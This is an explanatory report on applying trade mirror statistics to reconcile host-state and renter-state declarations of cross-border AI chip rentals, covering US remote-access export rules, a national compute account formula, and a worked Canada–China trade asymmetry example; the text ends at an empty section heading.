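# Mirror statistics for reconciling host-declared and renter-declared AI compute

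## What are mirror statistics, and how would they apply to rented AI compute?

Mirror statistics are two parties' separate records of the same flow, set side by side. The term comes from foreign trade. When a firm in Canada ships a container of machinery to Mexico, Canadian officials record an export and Mexican officials record an import. Both entries describe the same shipment, so they ought to match. The British government's guidance *UK trade in goods statistics* says that such records often don't match.

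Statisticians call the mismatch a bilateral asymmetry, and it can be very large. *Reflecting Methodological Causes of Bilateral Asymmetry*, a United Nations Statistics Division paper by Muryawan, Nyirongo and colleagues, reports that in 2014 the United States recorded $240.6 billion of exports to Mexico, while Mexico recorded $195.3 billion of imports from the United States. Much of the difference came from goods made elsewhere that passed through the United States on the way to Mexico. The United States counted them as exports, while Mexico recorded them as imports from the country of origin.

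Customs officers also use the comparison to look for fraud. Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier (2023), in *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations*, a manual for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), trace this use to economist Jagdish Bhagwati's 1964 study estimating customs fraud in Turkey. Their method compares the importing country's figure with the exporting country's for one product over one period. In their made-up table, both countries report 261 for one product, while for another the importer reports 98 and the exporter 121. For a third, the exporter reports 3 and the importer reports nothing, which they call a "lost export". For a fourth, the importer reports 2 and the exporter reports nothing, which they call an "orphan import". They insist on keeping unmatched entries in the analysis because such entries may reveal goods that traders smuggled or declared under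 the wrong heading.

When a company in one state rents AI chips located in another, both states could record the rental, as they do for traded goods. The state with the chips would declare it as an export, and the customer's state would declare it as an import. No state or treaty body is known to collect such paired declarations, and there seems to be no published design for a scheme. Even the broader international proposals for governing compute (computing power) remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Those proposals also depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters built into the chips. Paired declarations would need no new hardware, which is a large part of their appeal, but they would come with no proof that either declaration is true.

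### Chips, data centers and rental

AI chips, also known as accelerators or GPUs, are processors that perform the large amount of arithmetic AI requires. Developers use large numbers of them to do research, train models and run the finished models, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Thousands of chips are housed together in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections.

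Chips differ in computing power, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's main product, and it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue by the time of The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but analysts still use it as the unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents.

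Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent some of their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from such providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. So the company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it, and the owner, the user and the chip can each be in a different country.

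A cloud customer uses the provider's chips remotely, sending code and data over the internet and receiving the results. The IMF's *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft for statisticians, includes "measured resource usage" in its definition of the service. Without some measurement of this kind, neither state would have anything to declare.

Companies routinely rent AI chips across borders. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to around 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. Tencent, a far larger Chinese company, agreed to pay a cloud firm in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. In INF Tech's case, Indonesia is the host state, where the rented chips are located, and China is the renting state, to which the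 customer is attributed.

The natural unit for a rental is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip of a stated type available or in use for one hour. Providers already price this way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* reported a rate of about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, or about 75 cents per chip-hour. Counting available hours can give a very different total from counting hours in use. A customer who reserves 1,000 chips for a day and leaves them idle half the time has 24,000 chip-hours available but uses 12,000. In the rest of this section, "chip-hours" means available chip-hours.

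### Why charge the renting state?

Agreements to limit AI could use a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The parties could state it as a total number of operations, as a processing speed, or as total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. If an agreement gave each state such a ceiling, it would need a rule for deciding which state's ceiling a rented chip counts against.

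The simplest approach is to count compute by location. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration suspended before it took effect, capped chips by importing country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap for countries in the rule's second tier as 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, which implies about 15,800 TPP per H100. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* likewise counts cloud compute by physical location.

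A state that has reached its ceiling can stop importing chips and rent them abroad instead. Tan gives this as the main argument for extending US export controls to the cloud: restricting chip sales makes little sense if the same customers can use the chips remotely, and remote use is enough to train the most advanced models. An agreement with national ceilings would have the same loophole.

The size of this gap is hard to estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and considers the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. King also cites an estimate of about 1 million by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which would raise China's access to compute by at least 80 percent. If that is right, a ceiling that ignored rentals would miss more than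 two fifths of the compute available to Chinese companies. These figures are rough, and King's main conclusion is that nobody outside the providers knows the real amount.

Counting rented compute toward the renting state's total has drawbacks. The host keeps the chips and can take them back when the contract ends, or sooner if it is willing to break the contract, so a state could lower its own total on paper while the chips stayed on its soil. It may also be hard to verify who is renting, because inspectors can count chips in a building but several shell companies may hide a customer's nationality. An agreement might split the compute between the two states' totals, or count it toward the host's total until the renting state accepts it. But any rule that moves compute from one state's total to another's depends on knowing how much to move, which is the quantity both states would declare.

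### The national compute account

Suppose an agreement charges rented compute in full to the renting state. Each state then has a national compute account: its installed compute, minus what it rents out abroad, plus what it rents in from abroad. In symbols,

N = K − H + R

where, for a given quarter,

- N is the state's account;
- K is the number of chip-hours that all the AI chips on its territory could supply;
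- H is the number of chip-hours that the state, as host, declares rented to customers abroad;
- R is the number of chip-hours that the state, as renting state, declares its own customers rented from abroad.

The formula excludes rentals between two parties in the same state. It is meant for testing the idea and does not come from any treaty or statistical manual.

A cross-border rental should appear in two accounts, with a minus sign in the host's and a plus sign in the renting state's. Adding up the accounts of every state in the world gives

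total N = total K + (total R − total H)

Total K is the world's installed compute. If the two declarations of every rental agree, the bracket is zero and the national accounts add up to what exists. Otherwise the sum is wrong by exactly the renter-declared total minus the host-declared total. For a single pair of states the gap is the host-declared figure minus the renter-declared figure, so the error in the world sum is all the gaps added together with the sign reversed. (Customs analysts subtract exports from imports, so a shortfall on the importing side is negative for them and positive here.)

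World imports of a product should roughly equal world exports of it, but trade statistics for ships and floating structures fail this test. Muryawan and colleagues find that for about thirty years, reported world imports of these products have been only about half of reported exports, a gap too large for differences in valuation to explain.

A correct sum doesn't show that every entry is correct, because errors can cancel. If one renting state leaves out a rental of 5 million chip-hours and a host elsewhere leaves out a different rental of the same size, the bracket is zero, but both accounts that depend on the missing entries are wrong. Geourjon and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen in customs data, where a broad class of goods can show no discrepancy while the products within it show large ones in opposite directions. They tell customs officers to compare data at the finest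 level of detail available.

One could also make the accounts balance by entering the host's declaration in both. They would then always balance, even if the host's figure were false, and the information in the renter's declaration would be lost. Users of trade data often do something similar when they keep one country's figure and discard the other's.

### One rental, four sets of accounts

In an invented example, state A hosts 100,000 H100-class chips. A 91-day quarter has 2,184 hours, so the chips can supply 218.4 million chip-hours. Customers in state B rent 45,800 of them for the whole quarter, or almost exactly 100 million chip-hours. B has no AI chips of its own, and neither state deals with anyone else.

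State A's fleet would be about 0.6 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so the rental is large enough to matter for the kind of agreement the paper considers. One of the tasks it lists is verifying that the use of known data centers is accounted for, and comparing A's and B's declarations would contribute modestly to that.

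The table gives the accounts in millions of chip-hours.

| Who declares the rental | Gap | A's account | B's account | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0 | 118.4 | 100 | 218.4 | 0 |
| Only A | +100 | 118.4 | 0 | 118.4 | −100 |
| Only B | −100 | 218.4 | 100 | 318.4 | +100 |
| Neither | 0 | 218.4 | 0 | 218.4 | 0 |

When both states declare, the compute moves from A's account to B's and the total is right.

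When only A declares, the result is a host-only entry, the counterpart of the customs officer's lost export. A subtracts the 100 million chip-hours but B never adds them, so 45,800 chips run for three months without counting against anyone's ceiling. This is a serious failure for an agreement meant to limit compute, and an omission by B is enough to cause it.

When only B declares, the result is a renter-only entry, like an orphan import. A still counts the chips as its own and B counts them too, so the two states appear to have 45,800 more chips than exist. This error doesn't threaten the limit, because it makes the total look too high, but it uses up more of the two states' combined allowances than it should.

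If neither A nor B declares the rental, the compute stays in A's account. The gap between their declarations is zero and the sum of their accounts is correct, as when both declare. But B had the use of 100 million chip-hours that don't appear in its account, and comparing the declarations cannot distinguish this from a quarter with no rental.

The example also shows why the comparison has to be made pair by pair. Sixteen million H100-equivalents supply about 35 billion chip-hours in a quarter, so if A's rental disappeared, the world sum would change by only 0.3 percent. Nobody knows the world total that precisely. Epoch AI derives its figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation from an estimated 20 million sold by assuming that chips start work a quarter after their sale, and a slightly different assumption would change the total by far more than the missing 100 million chip-hours.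 When A's entry is compared with B's, the same 100 million is the entire figure.

Pairing requires both states to take part. If B stood outside the agreement, A's entry would have no match, and the compute would drop out of the accounts even though no one had broken a rule. Geourjon and colleagues advise customs administrations to exclude countries that do not report from the comparison, because the missing reports would otherwise create artificial discrepancies. That works for finding fraud, but in a compute agreement it would leave the rented compute counted toward no state's total. One possible remedy, not drawn from any existing proposal, would be to let a host subtract only the compute it rents to states that also declare.

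## Who records cross-border compute rentals today?

Companies already hold most of what a government would need to calculate H and R, the two rental figures in the national compute account. A provider has to know how many chips a customer reserved and for how long, because it bills for them, and the customer has the contract and the invoices. Very little of this information reaches any government. The United States now receives the most, although in many of these rentals it is neither the host state nor the renting state.

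### The US rule on remote access

US export controls mostly apply when an item is shipped, and renting compute involves no shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, used to advise that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes that advice and notes that the bureau has now departed sharply from it.

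On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. A company now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. That list has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

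Chips that are already installed can also need a license. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies on a large scale, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator must apply for a license. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

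A "large amount" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips the customers can use. An H100 has a rating of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The table uses the ratings in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* and also shows how many chip-hours each group of chips could supply in a 91-day quarter.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Available chip-hours per quarter |
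|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.66 million |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.25 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.73 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 0.49 million |

This threshold is low by industry standards. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP if they have the B200's rating, or seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to 540 million, or 45 times. If those rentals are still running, the data centers would need licenses for them unless the chips only recommend products or content, a use the rule exempts. In that case, the data centers would only need to report them.

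The threshold also measures speed, without specifying how long the chips are available. Access to 758 H100s provides about 127,000 chip-hours over a week and 6.6 million over a year, but the aggregate TPP is the same. A record that a data center crossed the threshold would therefore need dates and chip models added to give the chip-hours required for a national compute account.

### Whose compute counts, and where?

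The limit appears to apply to the combined access of all covered companies. WilmerHale describes the figure as the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data center. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese companies renting 76 H100s each would put a data center over the limit, though none would come close alone. The operator therefore has to keep a running total for a whole group of countries, but not the separate totals for China and Russia that a comparison between pairs of states would need.

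BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes these as separate sites joined by a physical or digital network into a single pool of computing power. Adding up their access stops an operator from splitting one large rental into several small ones. But the linked sites can be in different countries. If a provider pools chips in Malaysia and Indonesia for one Chinese customer, the combined figure is enough for the US rule, but neither host country could use it to work out how much compute to subtract from its own account. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest. Doing so would make their records much cleaner.

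The threshold does not cover small rentals at data centers with no link between them. In the last section's invented example, state B rented 45,800 H100-class chips. It could rent more than that from 61 unlinked data centers with 757 chips each, and none of them would need a license under section 744.24. Finding 61 willing providers would be difficult, and the scattered chips would be of little use for one large training run, which needs closely connected chips, but they would be good enough for running finished models.

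The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Chinese company rents through an intermediary or pays a company elsewhere to train a model for it. Holland & Knight quote the rule's preamble as covering a data center whose customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for, or supplies them to, a company from a listed one. This goes well beyond chip rental. If a company trained a model on its own initiative and then supplied it to a Chinese buyer, a national compute account would presumably attribute the compute to that company's state, because the company itself used the chips. BIS could nevertheless count the same chips as access for China.

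Attribution by headquarters has a similar effect. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia, the contract is between parties in Singapore and Malaysia, but the US rule treats the customer as Chinese. That makes sense for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but it creates considerable accounting problems when one state records rentals by the customer's headquarters and another by the contract.

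### Who has to keep what?

The new paperwork starts with the chip seller. To show that it doesn't have "knowledge" of a forbidden use, the seller must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any customer. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding the question. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

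A seller that ships chips without a license must also tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use would need one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS considers chip diversion especially likely in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It waives a new license requirement for US-owned companies in these countries if the supplier files a separate monthly report on the chips going to them. According to the same article, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

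That is a good record of where chips were shipped, but it doesn't cover rentals. A report that 5,000 B200s went to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia would not show that a customer rented 1,000 of them six months later.

| Record | Who makes it | Who gets it | What a rental account would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, including ownership | Data center | Chip seller, which must be able to show them to BIS | Chip-hours |
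| License application | Chip seller or data center | BIS | Rentals below the threshold and rentals to companies from unlisted countries |
| Monthly report for the five countries | Chip supplier | BIS | The customers who rent the chips, and for how long |
| Report on exempt recommender systems | Party that relies on the exemption | BIS | All other rentals |

Neither the host government nor the renting state's government appears in the table. Under this rule, an Indonesian data center may have to explain its Chinese customers to an American chip supplier, which may have to explain them to the US government, but the Indonesian government receives nothing unless it asks. It may well start asking who rents chips on its territory, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chip exports.

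BIS may also learn about older rentals. It claims that a section of the regulations dating from 2023 already applied where a company from a listed country was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. Holland & Knight report that the bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster call BIS's reading of the law for these earlier deployments contestable, and companies that relied on the bureau's previous advice could understandably object. Some companies will probably disclose to reduce a possible penalty, but others will prefer to keep quiet, so the disclosures would be a poor sample of past rentals.

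### The United States as host

Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so, as National Law Review's *Toaster* article points out, it doesn't cover computing power rented from a data center inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia triggers the rule, but if it rents them in Virginia, the rule gives BIS no record, even though the United States is the host state. This omission matters because so many of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

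In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. Even a final rule would have left the identity records with the providers. The government would have received reports of some training runs, but not total chip-hours by country.

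Congress has considered both less and more demanding measures. The Cloud Security Act, introduced by two House members in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports of suspicious customers may help investigators, but they can't fill in a national account because most rentals aren't suspicious and nobody would report them.

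The Remote Access Security Act would go further and give BIS explicit authority over foreign adversaries' remote access to controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority, but has now issued its rule without the bill. A court could decide that the bureau exceeded its authority, and BIS could change the interim rule after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Any verification scheme that used these records would depend on a rule that is only weeks old and legally uncertain.

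A January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China also covers the recipient's procedures for screening customers and preventing unauthorized remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury. China is the host in this case, but it is unlikely to base a declaration of foreign customers on procedures that the US requires as a condition of sale.

### Counting chips where they stand

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped most countries at 790 million TPP each by default, but governments that made satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes a "race" in which importers would compete for their country's quota unless they obtained a special authorization with a separate and much larger limit.

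Suppose Tencent's 15,000 B200s were in Malaysia instead of Japan, an ally that the Diffusion Rule did not cap. Under that rule, their 540 million TPP would have used 68 percent of Malaysia's default allocation, even though a Chinese company had the use of them. Under the November 2026 rule, the same 540 million TPP counts as access for Chinese companies, and Malaysia has no ceiling. In the terms of the national compute account, the Diffusion Rule's allocations limited K, the chips on a state's territory, while the new rule covers one part of H, the chips a host rents out.

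The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries, wherever the chips were going. It never produced any data, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The new rule formally rescinds it.

Location is a practical basis for records because the host can observe it. Chips arrive through customs, and a data center needs a building and a power supply. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help Malaysia estimate how many chips it has and, very roughly, how heavily they are used. But a chip's power use doesn't depend on where its user is, so Malaysia would still have to ask the operators about their customers.

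### What does the renting state know?

The customer's government is in a worse position because it has no building to inspect or shipment to stop. A company that rents chips abroad doesn't normally have to tell its government how many it is using.

Governments can see some of the payments for these rentals. A company deducts its cloud bills as a business expense, and in the European Union a business that buys services from abroad generally has to account for value-added tax on them itself. Listed companies often disclose large purchase commitments to investors. A tax office could learn from such records that a company paid a foreign cloud provider $50 million, and an auditor with access to the contract could learn what the money bought. Tax offices have little reason to record the number of chips, because no tax depends on it.

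The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a record of use. Developers who offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must document the computing resources they used for training, and must notify the European Commission if the total passes 10^25 operations. These duties apply wherever the chips were, so they would cover training on rented chips abroad. But the record is organized by model and doesn't have to separate rented chips from owned ones or one host state from another. It also leaves out most of the computing power that companies use to run models, and it covers American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe as well as European ones. If renting states made declarations, the record would be very useful for checking them.

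### Why trade statistics don't give chip-hours

Cloud rentals should already appear in the balance of payments, the statistical record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world, as an import for the customer's country and an export for the provider's. Trade statisticians therefore have something like paired declarations for compute, but they can't simply use them.

First, the trade categories are too broad to isolate rentals of AI chips. The IMF's 2025 revision of its balance-of-payments manual, known as BPM7, places cloud computing among computer services, which also include software and data processing. The *Handbook on Measuring Digital Trade* (2023), by the IMF, the OECD, the UN's trade and development body and the World Trade Organization, treats cloud services as digitally delivered trade, meaning trade delivered over computer networks. These classifications are sensible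 for measuring the digital economy, but cloud spending also includes companies' payments for email, file storage and office software, so the total doesn't show how much went to renting AI chips.

The statistics also follow the parties to the transaction. Each company belongs to the economy where it mainly operates, regardless of where the equipment is. Suppose a company in China pays a provider in Singapore for chips that the provider runs in Malaysia. China records an import from Singapore, and Singapore records an export to China. The two entries may match, but neither includes Malaysia, the host state. If the customer is instead the Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, both parties are in Singapore, so there is no cross-border sale of the service to record. The chips are still in Malaysia, though, and the customer would count as Chinese under the US rule.

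Statisticians also can't convert a payment into chip-hours without knowing the price per chip-hour. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s. If the contract lasts one year, the chips supply 131 million chip-hours at about $9.13 each. If it lasts three years, they supply 394 million at about $3.04 each. A statistician who saw only the $1.2 billion couldn't choose between these figures, and in practice wouldn't know the number or type of chips either.

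The uncertainty grows when a total mixes different chips and contracts. At the 75 cents per chip-hour that providers in China charged for A100s, $100 million would buy 133 million chip-hours, compared with 11 million at $9.13. A price index for each chip model could narrow the range, but large customers negotiate secret discounts, and a bill may include storage, networking and technical support. A company can also use its own chips through a foreign subsidiary at an internal price chosen for tax reasons.

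These statistics are still useful. If a government declared no foreign rentals while its payments to foreign cloud providers tripled, it would need to explain the discrepancy. Many statistical offices already survey companies about the services they buy abroad, and could at little cost add a question about AI chip-hours, the chip model and the country where the chips are located. No statistical agency is known to have proposed this. Companies would have to get the location from their providers, and the answers would normally be confidential, because survey respondents expect that their answers won't be used to enforce a treaty.

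### What would proposed agreements make states declare?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips and the data centers that house them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model being trained, that developers keep enough records to explain those snapshots to an inspector, and that governments track the chip supply chain so nobody can secretly stockpile chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would limit the scale of training and have the parties track AI chips and verify their use.

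These proposals go beyond counting chips by location. Shavit's snapshots concern what the chips do, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues likewise want to verify that the declared use of known data centers is complete. If such a system worked, an inspector at the host's data center could see a training run whether the customer was local or foreign. This is a fair objection to paired declarations, because the second declaration would then be unnecessary for many purposes. A ban on training above a certain size, for example, doesn't depend on which state the chips are counted against.

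National ceilings depend on knowing the customer's nationality. An inspector who knows exactly what a chip in Malaysia is doing may still not know whether the customer is ultimately Chinese, Singaporean or American. None of these proposals seems to require the customer's government to report what its companies rent abroad. They mostly rely on the state that has the chips, or the company that runs them, to account for everything the chips do.

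No government is known to collect the chip-hours that its companies rent abroad, by host state. The closest records measure money or training operations. Host states' records are also incomplete, but providers' billing systems already contain the basic information, and the US rule has given many providers a reason to find out who owns their customers. A host government could require its data centers to report totals by country, while a renting government would have to start with its own companies and could check their answers independently only against the records of providers outside its jurisdiction.

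## How far do two honest records of the same trade disagree?

If a host government and a renting government both counted chip-hours, their totals would almost certainly differ, even if nobody lied. Trade statisticians have compared countries' records of the same trade for decades, and gaps of more than 20 percent are common for goods. Gaps are often larger for services, which are closer to compute rentals. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts the 2024 gaps between Britain and 50 of its partners at 47.4 percent of their services trade.

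### Measuring a gap

Let X be the exporting country's figure for a flow and M the importing country's figure for the same flow. Analysts measure the difference in several ways, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a note by the United Nations Statistics Division (UNSD), reports that China recorded $27.3 billion of goods exports to Canada in 2016, while Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China. The table applies each measure to those two figures.

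| Measure | Formula | China to Canada, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | X − M | −$21.3 billion |
| Absolute difference | X − M, ignoring the sign | $21.3 billion |
| Ratio | M ÷ X | 1.78 |
| Difference relative to the exporter's figure | (M − X) ÷ X | 78% |
| Difference relative to the importer's figure | (M − X) ÷ M | 44% |
| Gap relative to the mean | (X − M) ÷ ((X + M) ÷ 2) | −56% |
| Absolute difference relative to the sum | absolute difference ÷ (X + M) | 28% |

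The same pair of figures can give a discrepancy of 28 percent or 78 percent, depending on what the difference is divided by. *Bilateral Trade Asymmetries in Asia Pacific* (Alvarez, De Vera and colleagues, Asian Development Bank) divides by the importer's figure. *Understanding Asymmetries Between BEA's and Partner Countries' Trade Statistics* (Garber, Peck and Howell, 2018) divides by the mean of the two figures. *Trade data defects and their implications for statistical inference* (Linsi, Burgoon and Mügge, 2020) divides by their sum.

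For compute declarations, the mean of the two figures seems the best denominator. Dividing by the importer's figure fails when the importer reports nothing, as in a host-only entry. Dividing by the mean gives +200 percent for a host-only entry and −200 percent for a renter-only entry, so the sign shows which side is missing. But no measure can show which record is right. Garber and colleagues point out that the true value may lie between the two figures or outside them.

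### Why honest records differ

*Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* (2023), a British government guide, sorts the causes of disagreement into methods, valuation, partner country and a remaining group that includes misclassified goods, late reporting and fraud. *Outlook on the future work to address bilateral asymmetries* (2021), which describes work at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, classes them as either reporting errors or differences in concepts and definitions. This simpler division is more useful for designing an agreement, because the parties can settle definitions in advance but can only look for errors afterwards.

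The most important conceptual difference is which country counts as the partner, as with the goods that reached Mexico through the United States. UN guidelines, summarized by UNSD, recommend that importers record the country of origin and exporters record the last known destination, so two countries can follow them and still disagree. Such re-exports are the largest source of distortion in goods statistics, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026).

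Sometimes better information on origin is enough to close a gap. *Asymmetry analysis for trade in goods statistics* describes a discrepancy between British figures for imports from the United States and American figures for the same exports. The likely cause was incomplete information on the country of origin, and the discrepancy disappeared in 2022 when the British data included this information.

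Valuation is a more predictable cause of disagreement. Countries usually value exports "free on board" (FOB), which includes the cost of getting goods onto the ship or plane. They usually value imports at "cost, insurance and freight" (CIF), so the importer's figure should be somewhat higher. The true margin depends on the route and the product, but statisticians often assume a flat rate. The IMF assumed 10 percent for many years in its database of trade between countries, then lowered it to 6 percent.

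Countries' trade statistics also differ in the territory they cover. The general trade system covers a country's whole economic territory, while the special trade system covers only part of it, so goods in a customs warehouse may not count as imports until they leave the warehouse, perhaps months later. Even without a warehouse, a ship can leave in one year and arrive in the next. Administrative rules can add further delays. In 2021, Britain let importers of many EU goods submit customs declarations up to 175 days after importing them.

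Reporting thresholds affect the two sides unequally. EU countries survey companies about their trade with other members but exempt small traders. When a multinational sells to a small firm abroad, the seller almost certainly has to report the sale, but the buyer may not have to. EU law requires members to capture 95 percent of the value of the goods they send to each other, while Britain aims for at least 90 percent of the value arriving from the EU. Two statistical offices could meet these targets and still differ by several percent unless they estimated the missing trade.

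Other causes mainly affect the figures for individual products. If the exporter and the importer choose different product codes, the total is unaffected but both products show a gap. Confidentiality has a similar effect, because a British trader can ask the government to suppress detailed figures that the partner country may publish.

One example in the British guide closely resembles renting compute abroad. When an Irish company's aircraft refuels at a British airport, Britain records an export of fuel to Ireland, but Ireland records no import because the aircraft uses the fuel in flight. Someone who rents chips abroad likewise buys something that never enters their own country, so a government that records only what arrives will miss the purchase.

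### Canada and China in 2016

UNSD's note, which adapts a study by Statistics Canada, takes the $21.3 billion gap and removes the known causes one at a time.

Differences in trade system and valuation explain none of the gap between China's recorded exports to Canada and Canada's recorded imports from China. Both countries use the general trade system. Canada values its imports free on board, as China does its exports, so freight doesn't affect the comparison.

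Differences in how Canada and China identify the partner country explain nearly all of the gap between their records. About $20.6 billion of Canada's imports from China arrived through third countries, including $16.7 billion through the United States and $2.6 billion through Hong Kong. Canada recorded these goods as imports from China because they were made there. China may have recorded many of them as exports to the United States or Hong Kong, the last destination it knew of.

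Timing accounts for another $234 million, or about 1 percent of the gap. The last adjustment removes $0.2 billion of foreign goods that China re-exported to Canada. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, using UNSD's rounded figures, including $20.7 billion for goods from third countries.

| | Canada's imports | China's exports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 48.6 | 27.3 | −21.3 |
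| Goods through third countries | −20.7 | | |
| Timing | −0.2 | | |
| Chinese re-exports of foreign goods | | −0.2 | |
| Adjusted figures | 27.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 |

The individual products reconcile less well than the total. Canada recorded $500 million of imports of Chinese video game consoles and similar machines, while China recorded $804 million of exports. Removing the $286 million that reached Canada through third countries from Canada's figure widens the gap from $304 million to $590 million, possibly because China knew some of those consoles were going to Canada and had already recorded them as exports there. For cellular phones, Canada's figure is still $687 million higher than China's after the same adjustment. Both remaining gaps are larger than the $0.5 billion left in the total, but they have opposite signs and largely cancel out.

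Trade in the other direction shows how a small gap can hide larger differences. Canada recorded $15.8 billion of exports to China, and China recorded $18.3 billion of imports from Canada, a gap of −$2.5 billion. UNSD subtracts $0.6 billion of re-exports from Canada's figure. It subtracts $3.5 billion of Canadian goods that came through third countries and $1.2 billion for freight and insurance from China's figure. The adjusted figures are $15.2 billion and $13.6 billion. The adjustments total $5.3 billion, and they shrink the gap and reverse its sign, to +$1.6 billion. The freight estimate is about 7 percent of the value of the goods without freight, close to the IMF's lower assumption.

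The adjustments explain almost all of the gap for light vehicles. Canada recorded $548 million of exports and China only $6 million of imports, and re-exports account for all but $1 million of the difference. Most of the gap for durum wheat remains unexplained. China recorded $213 million of imports from Canada, but Canada recorded no exports, and freight accounts for only $9 million. For cases like this, UNSD advises going back to the original customs declarations and, if necessary, contacting the companies.

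### How large are gaps across many countries?

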